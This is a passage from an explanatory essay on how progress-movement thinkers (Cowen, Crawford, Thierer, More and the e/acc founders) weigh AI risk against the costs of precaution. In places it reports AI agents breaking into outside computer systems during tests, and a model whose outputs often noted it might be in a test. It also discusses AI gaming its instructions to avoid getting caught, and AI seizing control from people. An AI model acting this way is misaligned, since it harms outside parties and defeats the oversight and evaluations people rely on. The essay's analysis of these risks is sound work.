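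Cowen expects large but fairly gradual change from AI. In a keynote summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he argued that human bottlenecks will limit AI's boost to growth to about half a percentage point a year. He predicted upheaval in jobs and social status but not mass unemployment, with new work in running experiments and gathering data for AI. He also called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. In 2018 he had worried that slow growth would let American debt reduce spending on science and defence, so AI is now part of his case for stability as well as his case for growth.

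The argument about rivals has become more prominent. In March 2026 Cowen published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* in The Free Press. According to its summary, it is tempting for the government to slow AI down, but America's enemies won't do the same. That summer a friend asked him what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." An AI-focused hedge fund had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, and he thought one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt. But he expects the technology behind AI to survive a crash, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

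Cowen's August 2026 post on put options came after AI companies had begun to disclose that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. He doesn't mention these incidents, and he ends by suggesting that AI will have some significant downsides but "really won't be that bad after all". None of the break-ins came close to threatening humanity, so he could accept that they happened and keep his view. But they are evidence about how AI systems behave when people lose track of them, and someone who thinks nobody can foresee where the technology leads has no clear way to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

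## Jason Crawford's view that safety is a kind of progress

Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, thinks people can foresee some of AI's dangers and should start working on them now, whereas Cowen thinks nobody can foresee where AI will lead in the long run. Crawford also considers this work part of progress, because he thinks a society advances when it makes its machines safer, as well as when it makes them faster or cheaper.

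If Crawford is right that safety is a kind of progress, admirers of technology have no reason to oppose safety work, and people who want safety will often need more technology to get it. People often discuss AI instead as a choice between safety and speed.

### The argument

Crawford starts with the dangers that existed before modern technology. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, a 2023 essay on his Roots of Progress blog, he points out that people have always faced fire, flood, plague, famine and violence, which could kill them suddenly at any age. A society that stopped inventing would still face whatever dangers it already had.

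People have escaped many natural dangers by inventing things. Critics tell Crawford that nature is too complex to control. In *How to tame a complex system* (January 2026), he replies that this is true but irrelevant. Irrigation, heated buildings and storm warnings have made people much less vulnerable to weather they cannot control. A steam steriliser kills all the germs on a scalpel, even though no surgeon can predict which ones will land there. Engineers cannot predict the next flood, but they can work out how high a once-in-a-century flood would be and build the levees higher.

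This partly answers Cowen, because it means people can protect themselves against things they cannot predict. But engineers know how high to build a levee from records of earlier floods, and there are no such records for AI systems more capable than today's.

New technologies also bring new dangers. Boilers exploded, the first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. Crawford counts solutions to such problems as progress too, including seat belts in cars and clinical trials in medicine.

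Safety work can take time and money, but a new technology sometimes improves safety and performance together. Electric light, for example, is more convenient than gas light and safer because it has no flame. In 2025 Crawford cited an 80 to 90% reduction in crashes and injuries with Waymo's driverless cars, and said safety advocates would demand any other measure that achieved this, even a costly one. If those figures hold up, delaying driverless cars in the name of safety leads to more deaths.

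The argument doesn't settle how much speed to give up when safety and speed conflict. Someone who wants to halt AI development for ten years to solve alignment could call that halt progress too. Crawford bases his case against such a halt on history, particularly on how people made earlier technologies safe.

### How cities stopped burning

Crawford's main example in *No silver bullet* (January 2026) is fire. Fires used to destroy large parts of cities regularly, including London in 1666 and Boston four times between 1711 and 1872. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed more than 3.3 square miles and killed roughly 300 people, according to *Why Fire Prevention Matters*, a guide from the Californian fire department SMC Fire.

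Cities solved the problem of fire with many measures at once. Steam and later diesel pumps threw more water, and hydrants supplied it. Professional brigades replaced volunteers, who were often untrained and sometimes fought each other at the scene. Fire spreads as a chain reaction, so minutes matter, and the telegraph, the telephone and automatic alarms each helped firefighters respond sooner. Builders replaced wood with brick, stone and concrete.

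Electric light and heat removed most of the open flames, but at first electricity made fires more likely, because much of the wiring and equipment was shoddy. Fire insurance companies, which had to pay for the damage, responded by creating Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test products. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, UL's engineers devised standards for electrical components, firefighting equipment and building materials. Its label became a valued mark of quality, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to pass the tests. Crawford says that arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances.

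Stopping fires from spreading between buildings did not protect the people inside them. In 1903 a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed 602 people, about twice as many as the fire that had burned down much of the city. According to Security Today's *From Curfew to Modern US Fire Safety* (2013), the theatre had no sprinklers or emergency lighting, and the curtain meant to contain a stage fire didn't work properly. After this and similar disasters, building codes required enough exits for everyone, unlocked doors that open outwards, and fire-resistant furnishings.

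Crawford says that fires are now far less lethal and that great city fires have largely ended, although wildfires destroyed much of Lahaina in Hawaii in 2023 and whole neighbourhoods of Los Angeles in 2025. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to UL. In his 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, Crawford said that only UL's work had made the dramatic reduction in fires possible. His 2026 essay makes UL one item in a long list, which is more believable. Hydrants, alarms, concrete and product testing spread over roughly the same period, and he gives no yearly death rates that might help separate their effects.

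### How factories became safer

Crawford does give death rates for factories. His essay *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, subtitled *How factories were made safe*, opens with Angelo Guira, who started work in a steel factory at sixteen. His job was to pull a lever each time a red-hot pipe dropped into a trough. About a year later, a second pipe arrived before he had cleared the first, and the collision drove one pipe through his body.

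In 1907 about 220 of every 100,000 full-time workers in the American iron and steel industry died on the job. By 2019 the rate had fallen almost 90%, to 26.3. Over a thirty-year career, a worker's chance of being killed on the job would be about one in sixteen at the 1907 rate and about one in 130 at the 2019 rate.

Workers' compensation laws were an important part of this. Injured workers had usually needed to sue and prove that their employer was at fault. The new laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, so each accident now cost the company money. According to the US Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, Wisconsin set up the first state system in May 1911, and 46 jurisdictions had such laws by 1921.

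The Canadian province of Ontario first tried to make factories safer through safety standards and inspectors. In *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939*, Silvestre finds that this failed to reduce accident rates, and that employers invested in safety once a compensation law gave them a financial reason to. Ontario got better results by making accidents expensive for employers than by regulating their factories directly.

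### The objection that safety came after the deaths

The main objection to Crawford's view also comes from these histories. Safety usually came after people had died, and often because a legislature or a court forced owners to act. Ewen's *Why red tape saves lives* describes how British governments reformed fire law in reaction to fires that killed many people, and calls the acts passed between the late 1950s and the 1970s "tombstone" legislation.

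Safety sometimes lagged even when the dangers were known. According to a US Department of Labor history, the Massachusetts labour statistics bureau warned in 1870 about unguarded machines and too few ways to escape a fire, and concluded that only "detailed enactment" could prevent these evils. Forty-one years later, locked doors trapped many of the workers when the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York caught fire.

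Wealth and technology weren't enough to make work safe either. According to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, nineteenth-century American railways were much more dangerous to their workers than British ones. Long distances and thin traffic led American companies to economise by building poor track and using few signals, and so did high wages, which are a sign of a prosperous country.

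The objection is more serious for AI. After the Iroquois fire, people in Chicago could investigate it and change the building code, but an AI catastrophe on the scale some people fear might leave nobody to learn from it.

Crawford concedes much of this. In the 2023 essay he says that learning from disasters was a reliable way to become safer, and that its only problem was that people had to die first. He answers that societies became more careful during the twentieth century. They began to test drugs before selling them and inspect buildings before letting the public in. Engineers have tested driverless cars far more thoroughly than anyone tested the first cars. Genetic engineers paused some of their experiments for about eight months before the Asilomar conference of 1975, where they agreed on safety procedures. Crawford approves of that pause, and thinks a ban on research can make sense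 if it is narrow or temporary.

Crawford's account of fire safety includes building codes, education and training as well as pumps and sprinklers, so he does not claim that engineers achieved safety by themselves. This account is a good reply to anyone who says that safety work can never come before the accidents. It is a weaker reply to the point about compulsion, because governments require most of the things he cites as examples of foresight.

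### Solutionism

Crawford advocates an attitude he calls "solutionism", which means looking for a technology's dangers and admitting that they are real, in order to solve them and let the technology go ahead. He contrasts solutionists with complacent optimists, who dismiss the risks, and with defeatist pessimists, who see the risks and want to stop.

Crawford develops the idea in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of 21 essays he completed in October 2025, which MIT Press plans to publish as a book in early 2027. One chapter, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, lists "rogue AI" alongside pollution, accidents and radiation as risks that come with progress. Crawford wants people to investigate "at the first hint of a problem" instead of waiting until nobody can ignore it.

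He also has a political reason. The public was already worried about AI in 2023, and he expected governments to adopt someone else's plan if people who like technology offered no plan that let AI development continue. People who deny the risks also lose credibility, and with it their influence over what happens.

Other writers use "solutionism" as a criticism. Pi (2025) argues in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* that AI safety research too often assumes that human-level AI is inevitable, neglects who has the power to set the research agenda, and leaves governance to a closed circle of experts. Crawford's version includes law and education as well as technical solutions. But he assumes that AI should go ahead, and calling his view "solutionism" doesn't justify that assumption.

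Solutionists can also disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. One might think that almost any serious attempt will work, while another might think that the first ten ideas will fail for reasons nobody expects and that a single mistake could be fatal. They would disagree about whether to release the next model, even though they share an attitude.

### Four ways of looking at AI risk

How hard the problem looks depends partly on what people compare AI to. Crawford described four "lenses" in his March 2023 essay *Four lenses on AI risks*. He also discussed them that July when Gus Docker interviewed him for *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

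The first lens is that AI is software, and all software has bugs. Engineers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so they understand these systems poorly. Testing will find some of the bugs, but others will appear only in use. Such bugs are enough to cause disasters when AI controls aircraft, power plants or financial markets, even if it has no goals of its own.

AI is also a complex system, like the financial system, which can seem stable and then collapse with little warning. Small changes can have disproportionate effects, and in practice nobody can understand all the ways AI might fail.

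The third lens is to see AI as an agent that acts on someone's behalf. Employers already face the problem that an employee who wants a bonus may do whatever earns it, at the company's expense. Similarly, an AI system might follow its instructions literally but defeat their purpose, or learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to follow the rules. People control each other with laws, reputation and limits on power, and Crawford thinks we should give AI no more freedom and no less scrutiny than we would give a human.

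The last comparison is with a far more advanced culture or a more intelligent species. European empires quickly dominated other societies, and humans came to dominate other animals. At best, people would benefit from the newcomer or live comfortably as its pets. At worst, it would enslave them, exterminate them or let them die out through neglect. Crawford sees this as an extreme case of the agent problem, in which the agent is much more powerful than the people it is supposed to serve.

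The history of fire and factories helps most with the first three lenses, because engineers and managers have long experience with faulty products, fragile systems and dishonest agents. It helps much less with the fourth, which concerns an AI that society could not overpower, because laws and inspections depend on society being able to overpower the agents they govern. Crawford wrote that how much someone worries about existential risk probably depends on whether scenarios of this fourth kind seem far-fetched or obvious to them, but he did not say how they seemed to him.

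### His policy views in 2024

In the exchange with Collier, Crawford proposed policies based on this outlook. He wanted tests before release, monitoring in use, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He also wanted companies to adopt something like responsible scaling policies, which commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

The new agency Crawford opposed most was one that would have to approve each system and would see its job as making sure that systems are "proven safe". He also rejected licences for chips and training runs, along with a global system to track them, which he thought would require a frightening amount of surveillance. He had explained in 2023 that he feared AI would go the way of nuclear power, with regulators approving nothing and progress stalling for decades. He preferred the US Department of Transportation's approach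 to driverless cars, under which companies had kept developing the technology and put it on the roads in cautious steps.

Crawford's first lens supports a good argument against requiring developers to prove their models are safe. If some bugs appear only in use, no developer could prove that a model has none, so a strict regulator would never approve any model. But the tests he wants before release would miss the same bugs, so his plan depends heavily on monitoring and on society's ability to withstand the failures that get through.

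His examples of foresight are a bigger problem for him. In the United States, a new drug needs a regulator's approval before it goes on sale, and a restaurant has to pass a health inspection before it opens. Crawford complains that the drug regulator makes medicines too hard to develop, but he doesn't want companies to go back to selling untested drugs. Collier pointed to aviation as an industry that has benefited from competent regulators. Approval agencies can stifle a technology, as happened with nuclear power, but the example of aviation shows that they don't have to, so the dispute is partly about which kind of agency the United States would get.

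Crawford compares METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The tests are similar, but the incentives behind them differ. UL's founders were insurance companies, which lost money whenever a building burned. Donors who fund tests of AI models don't pay for the damage if a model causes harm, and in his 2024 list Crawford doesn't say who would make a company test its models or hold back one that failed. The 2023 podcast discussed insurance, subsidies and rewards for people who report flaws as possible tools for AI. Insurance could work for ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurers as well.

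### Essays and link digests of 2025 and 2026

Crawford spent most of 2025 finishing the manifesto. Much of what he has written about AI safety since then is in *No silver bullet* and the link digests he sends to subscribers. None of the titles in his Roots of Progress newsletter from April to September 2026 mentions AI safety.

In *No silver bullet*, Crawford argues less with those who dismiss AI safety than with people who work on it. He objects that some of them reject any measure that would not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that they have reasons, since half-measures can lull people into a false sense of security and some disasters may be too large to learn from. But he calls their all-or-nothing thinking "counterproductive" and wants to adopt every measure that adds some security, as cities did against fire.

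Using several safeguards together is sensible if they fail independently. If each of four safeguards misses one problem in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one problem in ten thousand gets past all four. But if they share a weakness and all miss the same problems, one in ten still gets through. Unlike a fire, a capable AI system with the wrong goals might study the safeguards and look for a way around them.

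In 2023 Crawford had written that the most advanced AI systems did not yet pursue goals on their own. *As we may vibe* (March 2026) describes him running three or four coding agents at once. They behaved like clever graduates with no professional training, and he found that one wasn't writing automated tests, a basic practice in software. He taught them to write tests first and to keep their experiments away from real data. He expects humans to be "promoted" to managing AI and eventually to governing it. He says he could manage these agents only because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry, which suggests that the arrangement depends on managers who can tell when the work is bad.

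In his digest of 20 February 2026, Crawford showed more concern about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, than he had in 2023, when he stressed that readers could take AI risk seriously without assuming misaligned goals. He was commenting on research from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Crawford agreed that people had underrated such accidents, but he doubted that the finding would hold as AI improved, because a more coherent system is also better at pursuing a wrong goal. He concluded that the classic misalignment risk was no less worrying than before.

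The same digest reported trouble with testing, the first item on Crawford's 2024 list. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found no serious misalignment in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test. An AI system that can detect a test can behave differently during it, which is the problem Crawford described with his third lens.

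Crawford still seems to oppose broad regulation. Under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity", he reprinted in his digest a complaint by Dean Ball, a former Roots of Progress fellow who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball objected to a proposed New York law that would require estate agents who use AI to write yearly impact assessments. But the digest also advertised jobs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Publicly funded testing, without the power to forbid release, fits the position Crawford took in 2024.

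Crawford also reprinted a long post by Chris Painter, who works on preparing for highly capable AI. Painter wrote that the usual tests can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, and that better tests are slow and expensive. He asked whether society should wait to act until someone shows that the dangers are real. Crawford had rejected the idea that developers must prove their systems safe, but he did not answer Painter's question.

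## The case against the precautionary principle

Painter's question of whether to wait for proof of danger before acting is much older than AI. In environmental law, people who don't want to wait appeal to the "precautionary principle", the rule that governments should restrict a possibly harmful activity until someone shows it is safe. Progress advocates blame this rule for much of stagnation, and many see calls for AI regulation as applying the same rule to a new technology.

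### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has no single official wording. Governments agreed on one version in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off "cost-effective measures". This is a weak form of the principle because it applies only to serious or irreversible damage, requires measures to be worth their cost, and doesn't require anyone to prove that anything is safe.

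Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". They wanted precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and they put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". This version drops the condition about cost and no longer requires the harm to be serious.

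### Safety from trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave progress advocates much of their theory of safety in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his definitions of two strategies. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers that nobody predicted, "learning to bounce back" from them. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry that can respond quickly to a new disease provides resilience.

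Wildavsky thought modern societies put too much effort into anticipating dangers. Experts can list many possible dangers but can't tell in advance which will prove real, and each wrong guess uses resources that would have helped with the danger that did arise. Small failures also teach people things they could not have learned otherwise. Trial and error makes societies richer too, which he thought makes them safer. For example, an earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands.

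Wildavsky kept to this view when it was unpopular. The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, soon after he published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the meltdown, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the accident did not refute his view, because accidents show that risk is part of life.

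Katzman's 1988 review of *Searching for Safety* is friendly but questions the book's argument that wealth brings safety. Rich countries are safer than poor ones on average, but it doesn't follow that more wealth makes a rich country safer. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer. Katzman also thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and resilience, the general ability to recover. Anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose failures are limited, while resilience may be a better use of resources against unfamiliar ones. AI is unfamiliar, so this advice favours resilience, provided that people can recover from the failures.

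### Innovation as the default

In 2004 Max More, a philosopher who led a group of technological optimists called the Extropy Institute, proposed a replacement for the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* argues that freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. It says governments should count the benefits a restriction would destroy, treat natural risks like man-made ones, and restrict only activities whose possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". The first version mainly addressed people proposing restrictions. The 2005 revision also gives responsibilities to people developing a technology.

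More's principle is closer to the Rio wording than he suggests. Both allow proportionate measures against severe harm, and he gives extra weight to irreversible harm. They differ on severe dangers whose probability is unknown. The governments at Rio agreed that such uncertainty did not justify delay, whereas More wants evidence of a significant probability before acting. Much of the argument about advanced AI concerns this kind of danger.

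Virginia Postrel, a journalist, gave the movement another way to describe the dispute in her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. She contrasts "dynamism", an open-ended process of experiment and feedback, with "stasis", the wish to control the future. In an interview for Kabaservice's *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (2025), she describes dynamism as a form of liberalism that puts learning first. Her opponents include people who want to return to the past and a larger group of "technocrats", who welcome progress as long as it follows their plan. She presented these ideas at the movement's first conference, according to AEI's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024).

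Adam Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed progress studies in 2019 and has applied the same outlook to AI in detail. He calls it "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try new technologies without asking first, and the law deals with harm if it occurs. In R Street's *Weekend Interview* of March 2025, he calls the precautionary alternative the "mother, may I" approach.

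Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) proposes governing AI through lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection law and voluntary standards. He argues that rules written in advance will restrict AI systems over harms that never happen, miss harms that nobody thought of, and go out of date. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, makes a similar complaint about laws on new technology in general, that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

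### What waiting costs

Delay can also kill people. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay in approving it leads to 20,000 deaths. The families will probably never know that the drug could have saved their relatives. The victims of a drug approved too soon are easy to see, so an official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to wait too long. Wildavsky argued, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, that safety regulations must at least save more people than they kill. This is an argument for counting the deaths from both delay and early approval, and some drug tests would easily meet his standard.

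The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that nearly every choice carries some possible harm, so the strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids nearly everything, including precautions. For example, growing genetically modified crops might harm the environment, but banning them might leave people hungry, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein concluded that people who get clear advice from it are noticing some risks and overlooking others.

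The Wingspread group saw part of this problem, since it wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action". But doing that properly means comparing the risks of each alternative, which is what More and Thierer recommend.

The burden of proof also tends to favour incumbents. Products already in use often escape the test, so an old coal plant can keep running while a cleaner rival waits for a licence. A $10 million safety case is trivial for a giant company but may put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such measures do not address More's other worry, that large companies come to control the agencies that regulate them.

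### Nuclear power

The movement's favourite example of excessive precaution is nuclear power. Thierer quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve", so that builders never got the practice that would have made reactors cheaper. The safety figures are certainly striking. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, compares deaths from accidents and air pollution:

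| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, producing the same electricity from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, while the reactor would kill about one person every four years. Ritchie's nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary widely. A report for Green politicians in the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000. Adding even 60,000 deaths would bring nuclear power's rate to about 0.65 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a thirtieth of coal's.

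American reactors became much more expensive as the rules tightened. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. Reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun about five years later cost $1,800 to $2,500. A 1971 court ruling had meanwhile required fuller environmental reviews. The rules tightened again after the Three Mile Island accident, and reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident cost as much as $11,000 per kilowatt.

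It is harder to say how much of this the rules caused. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation can also raise indirect costs by causing delays and rework. But South Korea regulates its reactors too, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs there fell. The American rules probably did a lot of damage, though the industry's management seems to have contributed.

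Several researchers have estimated the deaths from doing without nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would have replaced it. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from coal pollution. In Japan, which shut down its reactors after Fukushima, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, attributes at least 1,280 deaths by 2014 to this drop in heating.

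So a policy adopted for safety can cause far more deaths than it prevents and still stay popular for decades, which is a serious warning to anyone designing AI rules. It doesn't follow that reactors would have been as safe without regulation. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building and released little radiation, while Chernobyl had no such building. The table also leaves out nuclear weapons, which could kill more people in a day than coal does in a year. Thierer himself accepts limits on civilian nuclear technology because of what people could do with it.

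The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is that even the worst reactor accident left people who could learn from it, while an AI catastrophe might not. This difference also weakens Crawford's comparison with city fires.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Sunstein rejected the strong principle but proposed a narrower one for catastrophes. He thinks special precautions make sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Regulators must still consider what the precautions cost and whether they create catastrophic risks of their own. His criticism of the strong principle is therefore not an argument for ignoring extreme risks from AI.

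*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, makes a more mathematical argument. It distinguishes harm, which is local and leaves survivors, from ruin, which is global and permanent. A society can recover from harm and average its losses against its gains, but it can do neither after ruin. If each gamble carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n independent gambles is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of surviving a hundred gambles is about 37%, however large the winnings along the way. The paper would reserve the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, and in those cases it would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to gamble.

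"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops. It does not apply the principle to nuclear power, because nuclear accidents are local. Farmers have now grown genetically modified crops widely for thirty years without anything resembling ruin. That record nearly rules out a yearly risk as high as 10%, but a yearly risk of 1% would still have left a 74% chance of getting through those thirty years. Since a good record alone cannot rule out a small risk of ruin, people have to judge whether the proposed mechanism is plausible, and most biologists think it isn't for these crops.

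*Big bang, low bar* (2023) applies a related rule to AI, that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before taking a risk seriously. But they should still need some evidence, because otherwise anybody could stop any technology by inventing a story in which it kills everyone. Thierer warned in *Existential Risk Emerging Technology Governance* (2020) that pundits were already calling almost every new technology an existential threat. The argument from ruin makes a small probability of AI catastrophe important, but it can't show that the probability is more than negligible.

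Precaution could also lead to ruin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if some future invention would let almost anyone destroy civilisation, preventing this might require constant surveillance of the whole world. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that giving a global government such powers would probably increase existential risk overall. A global tyranny would also be hard to undo. This is a good objection to worldwide control, but a much weaker one to requiring a company to publish its safety tests.

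### Who makes an exception for AI

Many people who worry about AI ask for much less than the strong principle. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, agrees with some of the movement's complaints and uses Postrel's terms to criticise proposals for licensing advanced models or for having only one or a few leading AI projects. But she argues that AI systems taking control from people would also end dynamism. She favours transparency, whistleblower protections and independent audits, all of which help people notice and correct mistakes. She would also add some "precautionary friction" before companies release the most advanced models openly.

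Others want developers to prove safety first. In the debate Shapira hosted, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the physicist Tegmark defended a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. His position is close to the Wingspread burden of proof, but it applies to a single technology with an unusually bad worst case.

Progress advocates mostly accept an exception for irreversible catastrophe in principle. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Crawford similarly approves of the pause in genetic engineering before Asilomar. Cowen's radical agnosticism leaves less room for an exception, since he considers each particular story of AI catastrophe unlikely. The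 investor Marc Andreessen makes no exception, and listed the precautionary principle among his enemies in a 2023 manifesto.

More clarified his position after the futurist David Wood challenged him. More had discussed an argument that AI would have to meet eight conditions to cause doom, including being deceptive and uncontrollable. If each condition has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all eight is only 0.4%. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, so their probabilities should be added. He wanted society to tolerate local failures and learn from them, but to treat global ruin differently. More replied in the comments that Wood was right about the full range of AI risks, and that he himself had been discussing one scenario. He still opposed a central AI agency, citing the American nuclear regulator, and preferred liability and insurance,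 although neither would help after extinction.

Thierer's exception is broadly worded. In 2022 he allowed the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or that directly threaten life, and he accepted precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons. Because he joined the items with "or", an irreversible catastrophe seems to qualify even if it is neither likely nor near. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his threshold more narrowly, as a "concrete, near-term threat", which would exclude most warnings about superintelligence.

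He has not extended the exception to superintelligence. His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (R Street Institute, 2023) argues that bans and pauses are largely futile because no major power will hold back while its rivals advance. *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, rejects a proposed American ban, warning of damage to growth, national security and free speech. These are reasons to doubt that a ban would work or be worth the harm it might do, but they do not show that superintelligence falls outside the exception he wrote in 2022.

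## Accelerationists, and how the progress movement differs from them

Thierer and Crawford want AI development to go ahead because they expect it to make people better off. The founders of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", argue from physics that it should go as fast as possible, and some of them would be content for machines to take humanity's place. Outsiders sometimes group e/acc with the progress movement because both like technology and distrust regulators.

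A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, which welcomes it as an overdue reply to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Marc Andreessen took up the cause in his 2023 manifesto. Crawford told Riskgaming that e/acc looked to him more like a meme or label than a movement, and that it seemed to have arisen in reaction to effective altruists who warn about human extinction.

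### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on Verdon's blog in July 2022, begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life emerged. England proposes that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms better at extracting that energy and at preserving and copying themselves. The e/acc founders conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.

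They treat evolution as a special case of this process, and intelligence as a faster version of it, because intelligent creatures find energy sooner than stupid ones. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whichever organisation uses them best. They trace this idea about capitalism to the philosopher Nick Land. They want to speed all this up and follow the "will of the universe".

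Their case against regulation uses a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state roughly like this:

rate at which average fitness changes ∝ variance in fitness

The founders want as much variety and competition as possible, because a population whose members differ a lot adapts quickly, and they object that regulators reduce both. They also think regulators are bound to fail, because officials work from crude models of a chaotic system, their information gets worse as it travels up the hierarchy, and corruption at the top spoils everything below. Even total surveillance wouldn't help, in their view, because officials would still have to simplify what they saw into a model that humans can understand.

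The part about ignorant regulators is ordinary free-market economics. Crawford calls the progress movement "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered across a society. The physics is much weaker. The founders cite a result that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

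P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(entropy produced)

A process that produces a lot of entropy is hard to undo, but it doesn't follow that whatever produces the most entropy will dominate the future. A forest fire turns the energy in wood into heat far faster than a living forest does, but nobody thinks the fire is a higher form of organisation.

Even if the universe did favour some outcome, people would still need a reason to want it. A reader made this point in a comment under the notes by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature intends her nutrients for younger living things.

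Fisher's theorem has a different problem. Selection raises average fitness by getting rid of the unfit. An economy with a thousand firms can lose several hundred and be stronger for it, but there is only one humanity, so a variant that destroys it leaves nothing to select from. Taleb and his co-authors raised the same difficulty about gambles that risk ruin.

### Machines as heirs

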